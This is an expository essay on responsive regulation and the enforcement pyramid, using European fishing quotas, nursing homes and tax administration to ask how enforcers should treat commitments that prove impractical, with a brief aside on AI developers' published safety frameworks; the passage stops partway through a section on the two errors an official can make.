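# Responsive regulation and enforcement pyramids for commitments that prove impractical

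## Enforcement styles and the problem of rules that cannot be kept

Much of the thinking about regulatory enforcement since the early 1990s has drawn on responsive regulation, a theory that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in a 1992 book of that name. An enforcer following the theory matches its response to the firm's behavior, starting with persuasion and moving to sanctions only if persuasion fails. The theory assumes that the firm can obey the rule and ought to. Where that assumption is wrong, the enforcer has to decide whether to tolerate the breach, revise the rule or punish the firm anyway. Public regulators face this problem, and so do people trying to hold companies to voluntary commitments, including the safety commitments of artificial intelligence (AI) developers.

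European fishing quotas are an example of how such a rule can arise. The European Union sets a yearly catch limit for each main stock and gives each member state a fixed share, which the state divides among its fleet. Nets do not sort fish by species, so a crew with quota left for plaice but none for cod may haul up both. Until the mid-2010s, the limit applied only to fish brought ashore, so the crew had to throw the cod back, although much of it was already dead.

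*Fisheries Enforcement in England* (2003), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports fishermen's views of this arrangement. They generally supported conservation rules but thought it pointless to discard dead fish. One industry representative said that a fisherman who saw a chance to misreport his catch would often take the risk rather than discard. The report also cites a survey of 69 fishermen, 20 of whom put their landings for the previous year at 25 per cent or more over quota. Nearly 70 per cent thought that their peers regarded breaking quota as "basically wrong but an economic necessity". For Scotland, estimates in Hansard (2003), the official record of the UK Parliament, put haddock discards in 2001 at 75 per cent of the catch by weight, or about 86,000 tonnes, but do not separate fish over quota from fish that crews threw back for other reasons, such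 as size.

Baldwin and Black's *Really Responsive Regulation* (2007) treats the case as a clash between what the regulators assumed and what the fishermen did. The quota system relied heavily on crews to report their own catches. Crews who found it unnatural to throw good fish away were likely to land some of it unrecorded, which would deprive the government of the information it needed to enforce the quotas and to find out whether they worked.

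### Two styles of enforcement

An inspector who finds over-quota fish on a quay can deal with the skipper in two ways. Compliance-oriented enforcement aims to put the problem right. Gunningham (2015), in *Compliance, Enforcement, and Regulatory Excellence*, describes it as a strategy of negotiation, information and education, with the threat of sanctions kept in the background for use only against a firm that still refuses to comply. It assumes that firms are willing to obey once they understand what to do and how. Deterrence-oriented enforcement seeks out breaches and penalizes them so that breaking the rule does not pay. It assumes that a business spends money on public goals only when the law requires it to and when it expects inspectors to detect a breach and courts to punish it severely.

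Persuasion and deterrence each work on some firms. Gunningham concludes from the evidence that persuasion helps firms that are willing to comply but can be disastrous with those that are not, and that it may discourage the better firms if they see lawbreakers go unpunished. Deterrence works better on small organizations than on large ones, and better on firms that weigh the costs and benefits of complying than on incompetent ones. Careless use of deterrence can breed a culture of resistance. Responsive regulation tries to combine the two through an enforcement pyramid, a series of responses that escalate from advice to the harshest sanction.

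A penalty deters a calculating firm if the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it exceeds the gain from the breach. The National Audit Office describes a master who landed 1.8 tonnes of Dover sole without a record, worth just over £13,000, and who paid £23,236 in penalties and costs after inspectors happened to see him. The auditors put the chance of an inspection on landing at around six per cent. If that were a skipper's only risk of being caught, the expected penalty for such a landing would be about £1,400, roughly a tenth of the value of the fish, and the penalty would have to exceed £217,000 to outweigh that value. The true risk is hard to know because inspectors concentrated on the ports and seasons where they expected trouble, and skippers chose nights and weekends when they expected no inspectors.

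If the government had raised fines and inspections until no skipper dared to land fish over quota, crews would have thrown more dead fish into the sea. Persuading skippers to comply would have had the same result. Either style of enforcement can succeed and leave the stock no better off, because both take the rule as given. Baldwin and Black similarly argue that responsive regulation concentrates on how best to enforce a given set of rules. They want regulators to measure how far compliance with a rule falls short of achieving its purpose, and to be ready to change the policy when the gap is wide.

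### Five kinds of impracticality

An impractical commitment is a rule or promise that a party cannot keep, or can keep only with a burden out of proportion to what it protects. A commitment can be impractical for several reasons, and more than one may apply to the same rule.

Some commitments cannot be kept with present means. The EU met this problem when it tried to end discarding. A 2013 reform introduced a landing obligation, which requires crews to bring ashore, and count against quota, catches that they used to throw back. The EU phased it in from 2015 and applied it in full from 1 January 2019. Crews had stayed within quota by discarding, and without it a boat that ran out of quota for one species had to stop fishing for all the others in the same waters, which the industry calls "choking". In evidence for *Fisheries*, a UK parliamentary committee report on the new rule, a fishermen's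 association argued that nobody can build gear that avoids unwanted catches of every species, because the fish differ too much in shape and size. Another witness described a trial in which a skipper received ample quota for six months under the new rule and used it up in five weeks. A boat could have obeyed by staying in port, but it could not obey and keep fishing a mixed ground with the nets it had. Better nets might change that for some stocks.

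A commitment may also be possible to keep but cost too much for what it achieves. Seafish, the levy-funded authority for the UK seafood industry, estimated that the landing obligation could leave £165 million worth of fish uncaught in 2019. One skipper told the committee that new nets had cut his catch of undersized fish by 87 per cent, with a 15 per cent loss on his other species. Whether such costs are disproportionate depends on the value of what the rule protects and on what other people could do to reduce them. Seafish's chief economist reported that some vessels would manage only about 60 per cent of the previous year's days at sea on the quota they held in January, but 98 per cent once owners had traded quota. Much of the burden on those vessels came from the slow movement of quota between boats, which governments could address without changing the landing obligation.

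The old quota rule had a different fault. It banned crews from landing cod that had already died in the net, although landing them did the stock no further harm. Norway aimed its rules at capture rather than landing. A ban on landing may still protect the stock, because crews who could sell their accidental catch would have a reason to catch more.

Other commitments can be kept but not verified. The National Audit Office estimated that the chance of inspectors boarding an English vessel on any given day of fishing was below one per cent. A thorough inspection took three to five hours. Document checks were far more common but were unlikely to reveal that a skipper had recorded the wrong species. Such a promise gives outsiders little assurance and burdens only the people who honestly keep it. Verification sometimes improves when inspectors check a different point in the supply chain. New Zealand,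 with some 450 commercial landing sites, found it too expensive to watch catches come ashore, so its inspectors turned to merchants' premises and paperwork.

The most disputed kind is the commitment that is costly only because rivals are not held to it. A boat might manage within its quota if every other boat did the same. If the others cheat, or fish under a laxer regime, the honest crew earns less and the fish die anyway. A third of the fishermen in the survey believed that most of their colleagues did not comply, and six member states police the North Sea, so no single government could assure a skipper that the others would comply. Gunningham counts this assurance among the main benefits of enforcement, because firms then know they are not fools to comply.

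People disagree about whether to release a firm from a commitment because its rivals are not bound by it, since the firm is not objecting to the rule itself. Any firm in a competitive market can make this plea, and an enforcer who accepts it from one firm will find it hard to refuse the next, until the commitment binds firms only when it costs them nothing. The natural remedy is also to bind the rivals, which does not require releasing the firm. The firm can reply that nobody has the power to bind its rivals, and that its own restraint then protects nothing. The strength of its case depends largely on whether its restraint would make a difference. One boat's restraint in a crowded fishery may make almost no difference to the stock, but a firm that is one of three or four in its field, or that would itself do much of the harm, has a weaker case.

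### Three responses and what each costs

An enforcer who faces an impractical commitment can tolerate breaches, revise the commitment or punish breaches. Tolerating means leaving the rule in place and not acting on a breach, openly or silently. Inspectors in English ports did this on a small scale by generally not recording minor transgressions, while the Royal Navy reported every infringement it found at sea. Revising means changing the rule or promise through a recognized procedure, as the EU did when it adopted the landing obligation. Punishing means penalizing the party that broke the rule or promise. In one case, agents were prosecuted after sole passed through a market under the names of other fish. The government estimated illegal sales at £180,000 in 2000, and the fines came to a little over £125,000. Some of those involved told the auditors that boats could no longer survive on their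 quotas and that the government must have expected them to cheat. The government answered that it had offered grants for taking boats out of service and did not accept economic pressure as an excuse.

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller offers a way to compare the three responses. He held that rules must meet eight requirements to count as law. They must be general, public, prospective, clear, free of contradiction, possible to obey and reasonably constant through time, and officials must act in line with the rules they have declared. Fuller called this the internal morality of law, and *Declaring Law* (2025), a law review article, acknowledges that the claim is still controversial. H. L. A. Hart, his best-known critic, objected that a legal system could satisfy such requirements and still be very wicked. Someone who sides with Hart can still agree that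 a lawmaker who neglects the requirements will have trouble getting people to obey the rules or think them fair. Fuller was explaining what makes a system of rules law, so using his list to choose a response to one bad rule extends it. When the list is used this way, each of the three responses has a drawback.

Punishing people for breaking impractical rules conflicts with the requirement that rules be possible to obey. The conflict is clearest when obedience is literally impossible and weaker when the problem is cost. The skippers who landed sole over quota could have thrown it back, so the objection to punishing them is that obeying would have been futile rather than impossible. Responsive regulation also faces an objection from the legal scholar Karen Yeung, reported by Baldwin and Black, that a responsive enforcer bases punishment on how cooperative a firm is rather than how serious its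 breach is. Under an impossible rule, a firm that openly says it cannot comply may look less cooperative than one that quietly falsifies its records.

When officials tolerate breaches, their actions no longer match the declared rule, and firms have to guess the real rule from what officials let pass. Tolerating breaches can also do practical harm. In fisheries, over half of the infringements recorded in 2000 and 2001 affected the accuracy of catch records, which scientists use to estimate the stocks. For cod in the Irish Sea in 2000, the landings figure that scientists used differed from the recorded one by 127 per cent. The auditors warn that breaches of the rules cannot explain all such gaps, and that several countries' fleets contributed to them.

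Frequent revision makes rules less constant. A single change does little damage, but each new version harms people who have arranged their affairs around the rule, and fishermen sometimes invest heavily in new gear to comply. After the landing obligation took effect, the number of exemptions rose by 300 per cent in many areas between 2017 and 2019, the conservation organization WWF told the UK Parliament committee. A revision can also make matters worse if people do not comply with it. Officials had set quotas lower to allow for the fish that crews would discard, and they raised the quotas when discarding was banned. The committee heard that crews who took the larger quota and kept discarding would remove more fish from the sea than scientists advised.

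The evidence since then suggests that fishing behaviour has largely not changed. CINEA's *Study supporting the evaluation of the landing obligation* (2025), a study for the European Commission, found isolated successes in reducing discards but little change across the fleet. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2026) concludes that the obligation "did not trigger evident changes in fishing behaviour", and attributes many of the fisheries policy's wider shortcomings to incomplete implementation. Europêche, which represents the fishing industry, wants a targeted revision of the policy, according to Baird Maritime's *Europeche calls for targeted revision of Common Fisheries Policy*. A lawyer at the environmental group ClientEarth argued instead that the law was sound and that governments had persistently failed to enforce it.

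### Safety frameworks

AI developers make their commitments in safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test its AI systems for, such as help with building weapons, and what safeguards it will apply if the tests find them. Companies write their own frameworks and can change them, so a developer that comes to regard a commitment as impractical can, unlike the fishing skippers, revise the rule.

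## How the enforcement pyramid works and how well it has done in tests

Responsive regulation grew out of studies of firms that, unlike AI developers, could not rewrite the rules that bound them. John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, interviewed executives of drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes and observed their dealings with inspectors. Some managers seemed to care only about profit. Others did costly things for patients or workers when no agency would have penalized them for refusing, and the same person could behave responsibly one month and cynically the next. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite 1992) proposed the enforcement pyramid as a way for an agency to deal with all these people without knowing in advance which kind it faces.

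### From persuasion to revocation

Ayres and Braithwaite's example of a pyramid has six layers. At the base, an inspector tries to persuade the firm to comply. If the firm keeps failing to comply, the agency moves up to a warning letter, then a civil penalty, which is a fine that does not require a criminal conviction, and then prosecution. The next step is to shut down the plant or temporarily suspend the firm's licence, and the last is to revoke the licence permanently. The width of each layer represents its share of enforcement activity, so most of the activity is persuasion and very little is revocation. Ayres and Braithwaite thought these particular layers might suit workplace safety, pollution control or nursing homes but not banking, and they cared more about the pyramid's shape than about which sanctions it contained.

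At the base of the enforcement pyramid, Australian nursing home inspectors bargained with managers. An inspection team drafted a report, negotiated the home's ratings and agreed on plans to fix problems. The team might visit again over the next month or two to check on the plans, and then did not return for a year or two.

Among the higher rungs, fines and prosecutions work on managers who weigh costs or care about their reputation. Revocation works whatever the managers think, because it puts the firm out of business. Some regulators told Braithwaite about nursing home owners who resented government instructions so much that they let the agency close their homes rather than comply, and a fine would not have changed their minds. Having several rungs also lets an agency match its response to the breach, whereas an agency that can only close a firm will seldom dare to do so.

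### Starting low, climbing and coming down

Ayres and Braithwaite presume, partly for practical reasons, that enforcement should start at the base, even with firms that inspectors distrust. Persuasion is cheap, and a mines inspectorate that prefers to prosecute will spend more time in court than in mines. Firms that expect punishment also look for loopholes, the government writes narrower rules to close them, and inspectors then concentrate on simple, visible breaches and neglect deeper problems. Where technology changes quickly, detailed rules fall out of date, so inspectors have to rely heavily on persuasion.

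Opening with a threat can also spoil cooperation the agency would otherwise have had. Chester Bowles, who worked on US price controls during the Second World War, thought that about 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The other 75 per cent would probably obey, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 per cent was credible. These figures are one administrator's impression, but they illustrate why an agency needs both persuasion and punishment. Threats may offend the 20 per cent, but the 75 per cent could stop complying if the agency never punished anyone.

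Friendly inspectors also learn more. In coal mines and nursing homes, Braithwaite often saw safety directors and directors of nursing take an inspector aside to describe a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, hoping the inspector would insist on it. Inspectors who arrived like police officers learned little. The informants also had a selfish reason to talk, since the agency sometimes punished people and they expected it to spare those who had helped.

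The threat of escalation matters because most enforcement is a negotiation. Langbein and Kerwin, whose 1985 analysis Ayres and Braithwaite discuss, showed that a firm may gain by refusing to comply at first, even when compliance would be cheap, because delay postpones the expense and the agency may settle for less. An agency that responds to delay with heavier penalties and more frequent inspections removes that gain.

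The agency should also come down the pyramid when the firm starts to cooperate. A firm that expects the same harsh treatment whatever it does has no reason to reform. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest keeping the painful part of a punishment short and letting the firm shorten it further by cooperating. They cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which persuaded the brokerage E. F. Hutton and the oil company Gulf to pay for independent lawyers. The lawyers reported publicly on misconduct and on which senior managers the companies should dismiss or demote.

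Baldwin and Black doubt that agencies can move up and down the pyramid so easily. Harsh sanctions damage the relationships on which persuasion depends, as Ayres and Braithwaite themselves recognize. Starting at the base may also be wrong when a breach could cause a catastrophe, because the agency may not get another chance. Offering advice also achieves little when the agency already knows that most offenders in an industry ignore it. Baldwin and Black say the agency may then do better to study the firms and choose a level of the pyramid for each type.

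### What the peak is for

Ayres and Braithwaite claim that an agency will punish less if its harshest available sanction is more severe. A firm that knows the agency can eventually close it has a stronger reason to settle early, so more of the agency's work stays at the base of the pyramid. They predict that cooperative regulation succeeds when the agency responds in kind to the firm's behavior, can escalate through a range of sanctions, and has a severe one at the top.

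The agency should keep the peak in the background. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a taxpayer who considers cheating, remembers the tax office, and drops the idea without working out his chances of being caught. He still thinks of himself as honest. If an auditor later treats an innocent mistake on his return as fraud, he resists and tries to win. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that people can feel trusted by someone with power over them as long as that person doesn't use it as an open threat, as an employee does when the boss hands over $50 to buy flowers for a sick colleague. Baldwin and Black later objected that a constant threat from above can make voluntary compliance at the base impossible.

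### Pyramids for industries and for good performance

The sanctions above fall on one firm at a time, but Ayres and Braithwaite drew a separate pyramid of strategies for regulating a whole industry. Its base is self-regulation, in which the government negotiates a goal with the industry and lets firms decide how to reach it. If firms abuse that freedom, the government can move to enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules and a public authority approves them and enforces them when the firm fails to. The next step is command regulation with discretionary punishment, in which the government writes the rules and officials decide whether to punish a breach. At the top, punishment is mandatory. Ayres and Braithwaite compare mandatory punishment to an army burning the bridges behind it to show that it will not retreat.

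The threat works partly through trade associations. An industry that fears tighter regulation has a reason to discipline members whose behavior might provoke it, and the government can bluff because the industry finds it hard to judge how likely the change is. Each step up, however, makes regulation less flexible and more adversarial. The loss of flexibility is serious when a rule is impractical, because officials who must punish every breach cannot overlook one that nobody could have avoided.

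John Braithwaite later added a pyramid of supports, after he and his colleagues realized that regulators should build on firms' strengths as well as fix their problems. Leading firms raise their own standards, and regulators then help the laggards improve. He has published a version for drug regulation, and South Australia's environmental regulator uses a simplified one. He also insists on tripartism, which gives public interest groups a formal part in enforcement alongside the regulator and the firm, because he believes that money will otherwise corrupt the relationship between those two.

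### The game between regulator and firm

Most of the reasons above depend on some managers having a conscience. In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984), the American political scientist John Scholz recommended a similar policy while assuming that firms only want to keep their costs down. Ayres and Braithwaite treated this agreement as one of the best arguments for their own approach.

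Scholz started from two pollution disputes in California. In one district, a firm and the local agency agreed on production changes that cut hydrocarbon emissions by more than the legally required scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gases, would have. The changes cost the firm perhaps $2 million a year. In another district, a firm fought a similar rule in court for years, then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it at minimal efficiency. Its approach probably cost more than $3 million a year and cut emissions by 75 tons at best. Scholz assumed a 100-ton reduction in the cooperative case for illustration and made up figures for two other outcomes.

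| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm pays $2 million; emissions fall by 100 tons | Firm pays $4 million; emissions fall by 125 tons |
| Firm evades | Firm pays $1 million; emissions fall by 50 tons | Firm pays $3 million; emissions fall by 75 tons |

The firm saves $1 million by evading, whatever the agency does, and the agency gets another 25 tons by being strict, whatever the firm does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so if they met only once, the firm would evade and the agency would be strict, although both would prefer the outcome in the top left corner.

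Firms and agencies usually meet again, however. An agency that plays tit-for-tat is flexible until the firm evades, strict in the next round, and flexible again once the firm complies. A firm that evades for one round and then returns to compliance saves $1 million at first but pays $4 million instead of $2 million in the next round. Evading therefore loses money if the firm values a dollar in the next round at more than half a dollar now. Scholz estimated from typical costs of capital that an average industrial company valued next year's money at about 0.8 of this year's, so it would cooperate even without any sense of duty.

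The effect of a rule's cost is easier to see in a simpler version, in which punishment never ends once it has begun. Suppose obeying costs the firm *c* per period, punishment costs it *P* per period, and the firm counts each period as worth 0.9 of the one before. A firm that always obeys pays *c* + 0.9*c* + 0.81*c* + ..., which adds up to 10*c*. A firm that breaks the rule pays nothing in the first period and *P* in every later one, which adds up to 9*P*. The firm therefore obeys if 10*c* is at most 9*P*, that is, if *c* is at most 0.9*P*.

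With a penalty of 5, the firm will therefore obey any rule that costs it up to 4.5. Suppose also that the public gains 8 in each period the firm obeys.

| Cost of obeying, per period | Total cost if the firm obeys | Total cost if it breaks the rule | What the firm does | Public benefit minus cost of obeying, per period | Penalty needed for obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 45 | Obeys | 6 | about 2.2 |
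| 6 | 60 | 45 | Breaks the rule | 2 | about 6.7 |
| 20 | 200 | 45 | Breaks the rule | –12 | about 22.2 |

If complying costs the firm 6, the rule is worth having but the penalty is too low, so the agency should raise it to at least 6.7. If complying costs 20, the public would gain only 8, so the government should find a different rule.

An agency that looks only at behavior cannot tell these two firms apart, because both ignore its advice and keep breaking the rule after it punishes them. If the agency climbs the pyramid until the penalty passes 22.2, both will obey, and it will record two successes even though one firm's compliance wastes 12 a period. If the firms know from the start that the penalty will rise that far, they will obey before the agency has punished anyone. In either case, the agency may never learn that the rule is wasteful unless the firm complains and the agency listens.

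Permanent punishment also gives a firm that has broken the rule once no reason to reform, because it will pay the penalty forever. Scholz makes the same objection to permanent blacklists. In this game, tit-for-tat deters just as well and lets a firm that has strayed return to compliance. A firm that breaks the rule for one period saves *c* and pays an extra *P* in the next, so it still obeys whenever *c* is at most 0.9*P*. However, forgiveness might weaken deterrence if breaches were hard to detect.

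A firm may also break a cheap and sensible rule because it is in financial trouble. If it is close to bankruptcy and values the next period at only 0.3 of this one, a penalty of 5 in the next period counts as only 1.5 now. It will obey a rule that costs at most 1.5 and break one that costs 2. Scholz expected firms on the verge of bankruptcy to behave this way.

Scholz treated rule-making as part of the game's environment and expected complying with a socially beneficial regulation to cost less than the benefit. He did not set out to deal with rules that cost more than they are worth, but he did show what happens when an agency asks for too much. In one invented example, firms cooperate if they value the next period at more than 0.67 of the present one. Raising the cost of compliance from $9,400 to $9,550 raises that threshold to 0.92. Raising it by $400 instead makes cooperation as expensive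 as being punished, and no firm will cooperate.

Flexibility has the opposite effect. If the agency lets cooperative firms use methods that cost them 10 per cent less, the threshold in the same example falls from 0.67 to 0.23. Adding sanctions instead, with reductions for cooperative firms, lowers it to 0.24. An agency might therefore get about as much compliance by giving firms more freedom in how they meet a goal as by threatening them, although both results depend on the numbers Scholz chose.

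The California agreement over the scrubber is an example of such flexibility. The rule required a device that cost more and achieved less than the alternative, and the agency let the firm depart from it. The arrangement was fragile because the agency consented only tacitly. The firm sent formal letters about its progress, but officials would discuss them only by telephone. The firm had to trust that they would not later demand the scrubber as well.

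### What the evidence supports

Scholz called for systematic tests in a range of enforcement settings, and Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted more empirical work before they built further on the theory. The game had some support from elsewhere. Tit-for-tat did consistently well in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, where strategies submitted by game theorists played each other in matches of about 200 rounds, and it usually produced cooperation in experiments with human subjects. Those players knew the payoffs and could see each other's moves, but inspectors often cannot tell whether a firm has complied. Scholz expected such uncertainty to lower the standard of compliance that an agency could sustain.

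Evidence for the claim about the peak came from a study that sorted 96 Australian regulatory agencies by how they enforced the law. One cluster had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, and hardly ever prosecuted anyone either. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, the broadcasting tribunal could revoke licences, and drug regulators could keep a product off the market after its maker had spent a fortune developing it. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that the data could not show which agencies achieved their goals. The pattern fits their theory, but it would also appear if the agencies were too timid, or too close to the industry, to use their powers.

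A British study suggests that an agency may not need severe penalties at the peak of its pyramid. For his 1984 book, Keith Hawkins observed water pollution inspectors whose cases led to tiny fines. The inspectors hid this by talking about the humiliation of appearing in court and by presenting prosecution as inevitable for anyone who refused to comply. Ayres and Braithwaite concluded from his account that what firms believe about an agency's powers may matter more than the powers themselves. They also doubted that such a bluff would last long in the United States, where firms are quicker to go to court.

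The nursing home research bears more directly on persuasion. Braithwaite and his colleagues accompanied inspection teams in Australia and the United States, interviewed managers and staff, and checked some of the managers' statements with residents and inspectors. In places where the agency never took legal action, they often saw for-profit homes agree to expensive changes. This is good evidence that persuasion can work without a threat, but it does not show how often, and Ayres and Braithwaite say the data cannot establish how common each kind of motive is. Braithwaite had also helped develop the theory he was observing in practice.

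The pyramid's most ambitious trial has been in tax administration. The Australian Taxation Office adopted a version of it, the Compliance Model, in 1998, and other countries later adapted it. Valerie Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (2007) introduces a set of studies of how it worked. In one of them, Vivienne Waller followed tax officers on visits to used-car dealers. The officers were supposed to check business registrations and start a cooperative relationship, but they were unsure whether they should also look for signs of evasion. The dealers did not believe the stated purpose, since the government already had the information, and the office sometimes acted on suspicions that arose from the visits. The cooperation at the base of the pyramid is hard to establish if firms suspect that a friendly visit is an investigation.

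In another of these studies, Eliza Ahmed and Valerie Braithwaite looked at former students who had to repay loans through the tax system. Those who were unhappy with their education or critical of the scheme were less willing to repay, and people who were less willing to repay tended to evade more tax. People who believed in the tax system resisted the temptation to evade even when they felt let down. The study was about attitudes rather than escalation, but it suggests that resentment of one rule can weaken compliance with others.

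Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, hypothesizes more generally that the strategy works best where people support what the law requires, accept the legislator's authority, and agree with the law about who is to blame. He draws on theories of compliance and ethnographic studies but does not test the hypothesis. If he is right, the pyramid will do worst with rules that people regard as pointless, as English fishermen regarded the duty to throw dead cod back into the sea. An inspector who appeals to a skipper's sense of responsibility may find that the skipper already thinks he is acting responsibly by landing the fish.

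Baldwin and Black add that firms often respond more to competition or their industry's culture than to the regulator's actions. In those cases, climbing the pyramid step by step wastes the agency's time, since a firm that breaks a rule because its rivals do may ignore several steps.

John Braithwaite's website lists research that he regards as evidence that responsive regulation works. It includes a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, a study of enforcement and company disclosure, and more than 100 working papers on tax, many of which rely on qualitative evaluations. The 2016 review supports the pyramid only to the extent that its studies examined a mixture or sequence of responses, because evidence that inspections or fines reduce offending is also consistent with deterrence alone.

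### Bad rules and unwilling firms

None of the fieldwork described above was designed to separate firms that would not obey a good rule from firms that faced a bad one. The nursing home research came closest, because it recorded why managers fell short. Some homes, including many run by churches and charities, gave the best care they could until the money ran out. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that a financial crisis may push such a home below the legal standard even though its managers care about the residents. They say the regulator must then punish the home to defend the integrity of the standard.

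That answer is reasonable if the standard protects residents from real harm and somebody else could look after them, but weaker if the standard costs more than it achieves. Ayres and Braithwaite do not ask whether the home's failure might be a reason to reconsider the standard or how the government pays for care. Elsewhere they describe a nursing home administrator who joked that the home would lose money if a resident became more independent, because government payments rose with the amount of care residents needed. A manager in that position has a financial reason to do the wrong thing, and neither persuasion nor a fine removes it.

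To tell the two cases apart, a test would have to measure whether each firm obeyed, what obeying cost it, and how much harm that prevented. In the numerical game, if the researcher records only whether firms obeyed, forcing the firm with a cost of 20 to obey counts as a success. Comparing firms that face the same rule and penalties but different costs would help, since a rule that only the firms with the lowest costs obey may be too expensive for the rest. This comparison would not show whether the rest could find a cheaper way to comply.

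### Why the pyramid spread

Regulators began using the theory before such tests were done. In *Applications of Responsive Regulatory Theory in Australia and Overseas*, Ivec and Braithwaite (2015) list dozens of bodies that use the theory or parts of it, in fields including food safety, mining, child protection, aviation and tax. They collected their material from the regulators' own websites and public documents and did not evaluate the results. They warn that it is difficult to know whether each regulator applies the principles or has only endorsed them.

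The pyramid appeals to people partly because it described what many inspectors already did. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020) quotes the legal scholar Christine Parker, who says that Ayres and Braithwaite gave a language and a rationale to practices they had observed, and made them ambitious without making them seem unrealistic. The same article quotes John Braithwaite's explanation that the theory reconciled evidence that punishment and persuasion each sometimes work and sometimes backfire.

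Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, notes that regulators have found gradual escalation hard to carry out in many respects, and asks why the idea remained attractive. He argues that the pyramid gave practitioners a theoretical defense of the professional autonomy they wanted, since it leaves them to judge when to persuade and when to punish. It also gave scholars, he says, a practical way to improve regulation without reopening political arguments about how far the state should control business. He thinks this suited a period in which governments preferred to keep the regulation of capitalist economies out of politics.

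Mascini argues that as the theory became popular, researchers reduced it to the pyramid and neglected the questions of value that had been central to Ayres and Braithwaite. His account explains the theory's popularity but does not show that escalation fails. Inspectors may like the theory because it gives them discretion, and that discretion may still be useful. His account also helps explain why researchers wrote much more about how to move firms up and down the pyramid than about which rules deserved the effort.

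The wider theory of responsive regulation leaves more room than the pyramid does for asking whether a rule is practical. John Braithwaite now describes flexible listening as more fundamental than the pyramid, and Valerie Braithwaite says responsive regulation requires, among other things, attention to opposing arguments and the reform of faulty processes. An official who listens in this way may learn from firms that a rule cannot work. The pyramid covers how to respond when a firm will not comply, but it has no step for changing the rule, so the official needs another basis for choosing between a heavier penalty and a different rule.

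## Telling an impractical commitment from an unwilling firm

An official choosing between a heavier penalty and a different rule needs to know why the firm broke the rule. Robert Kagan, an American political scientist, and John Scholz, who modeled regulation as a repeated game, gave a well-known answer in an essay published in 1980 and again in 1984. They and their assistants interviewed inspectors and managers in fields such as food, workplace safety and air pollution, and joined some inspectors on their rounds. They did not choose the agencies and firms systematically, so the interviews show how people explained breaches but not how common each explanation was.

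### Three reasons for breaking a rule

Kagan and Scholz used the term "amoral calculator" for a firm that breaks rules whenever doing so is profitable. The agency should inspect such a firm often and impose penalties large enough to remove the gain. A "political citizen" normally obeys the law but breaks rules that its managers consider arbitrary or unreasonable, and an official should negotiate with it. Other firms mean to comply but are too badly organized to do so, perhaps because their managers do not know the rules or fail to supervise their staff. These firms need an inspector who will teach them.

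Three skippers might land unrecorded sole for different reasons. One wants the money, another thinks it wrong to throw dead fish away, and the third has never learned to fill in his logbook. A fine large enough to deter the first would not teach the third to keep records, and sending the first on a training course would let him go on cheating. Kagan and Scholz concluded that enforcement based on any single explanation does harm when the breach has a different cause.

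The political citizen account is the only one in which the rule itself may be at fault. An official who negotiates in earnest may find that the managers are right, and so must be willing to compromise or to seek a change in the rule. Kagan and Scholz mention a US regulation that required better brakes on trucks. A court struck it down in 1978 because the new systems were unreliable and might have caused more accidents. The agency had apparently issued the regulation despite evidence of these problems, partly because it distrusted the industry's arguments.

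An official has to judge a firm's willingness and a rule's practicality separately. A manager may disagree with a good rule, and a firm may break a bad one for selfish reasons. An amoral calculator will break an expensive rule just as readily whether or not it is useful. A well-run firm may also look badly organized if nobody could do what the rule requires.

John Braithwaite later adapted the pyramid to different kinds of firm. According to Baldwin and Black, he recommended that officials start by negotiating with every firm and then escalate based on how they assess it. Officials would negotiate further with virtuous firms and deter rational ones, and they might revoke the licences of incompetent or irrational ones.

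### Overlapping motives

Baldwin and Black cite a 1994 article on motives in nursing homes, by Valerie Braithwaite and three colleagues, as evidence against treating the three reasons as distinct. Valerie Braithwaite's own classification describes a firm's attitude to its regulator. *Regulating Aged Care*, a book that came out of the nursing home research, lists her five "motivational postures" as resistance, game-playing, disengagement, capitulation and commitment. Parker's *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance* (2021) divides explanations of compliance into economic, social and moral ones, and notes that a single firm can have several conflicting motives at once.

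Ayres and Braithwaite describe a nursing home administrator who cried and said she cared about her patients when inspectors reported adverse findings. One inspector agreed, but another would say only that she cared "in her own way". When John Braithwaite later watched her for three days, he saw her act out of concern for residents, love of control and interest in money. Inspectors also found that the same company could be difficult or reasonable depending on which manager they dealt with.

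The evidence for the amoral calculator is also mixed. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai compared interviews with 410 chief executives of nursing homes with the homes' compliance records. They found partial support for the claim that executives comply more when they expect inspectors to detect a breach, but no support for an effect of the certainty or severity of sanctions. Both should matter to a calculating firm. The study covered small organizations facing a narrow range of sanctions, so large companies facing heavy fines may behave differently.

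Because motives are hard to read, an official will usually do better to examine the particular breach than to decide what type of firm committed it.

### Unreasonable in general or at one site

Eugene Bardach and Kagan's *Going by the Book* (1982) examines cases where the rule itself is at fault. They considered a requirement unreasonable if complying would not bring the intended benefit, or would clearly cost more than the benefit was worth. Some rules are unreasonable in general because their total cost across all firms exceeds the good they do. Others make sense for most firms but not at a particular site. For example, a rule that every workshop must install powerful ventilation may protect thousands of workers but make no sense in a workshop that opens one tin of solvent a month.

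An inspector can see on a visit to the workshop that the ventilation would be pointless there, but cannot tell from one visit whether the rule is unreasonable in general, because that depends on costs and injuries across the industry. The single workshop needs an exemption, while a rule that is unreasonable in general needs rewriting, because exempting firms one at a time would leave it in force for those that did not apply.

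### The two errors

An official can err by punishing a firm for breaking a bad rule or by excusing a firm that could have obeyed a good one.

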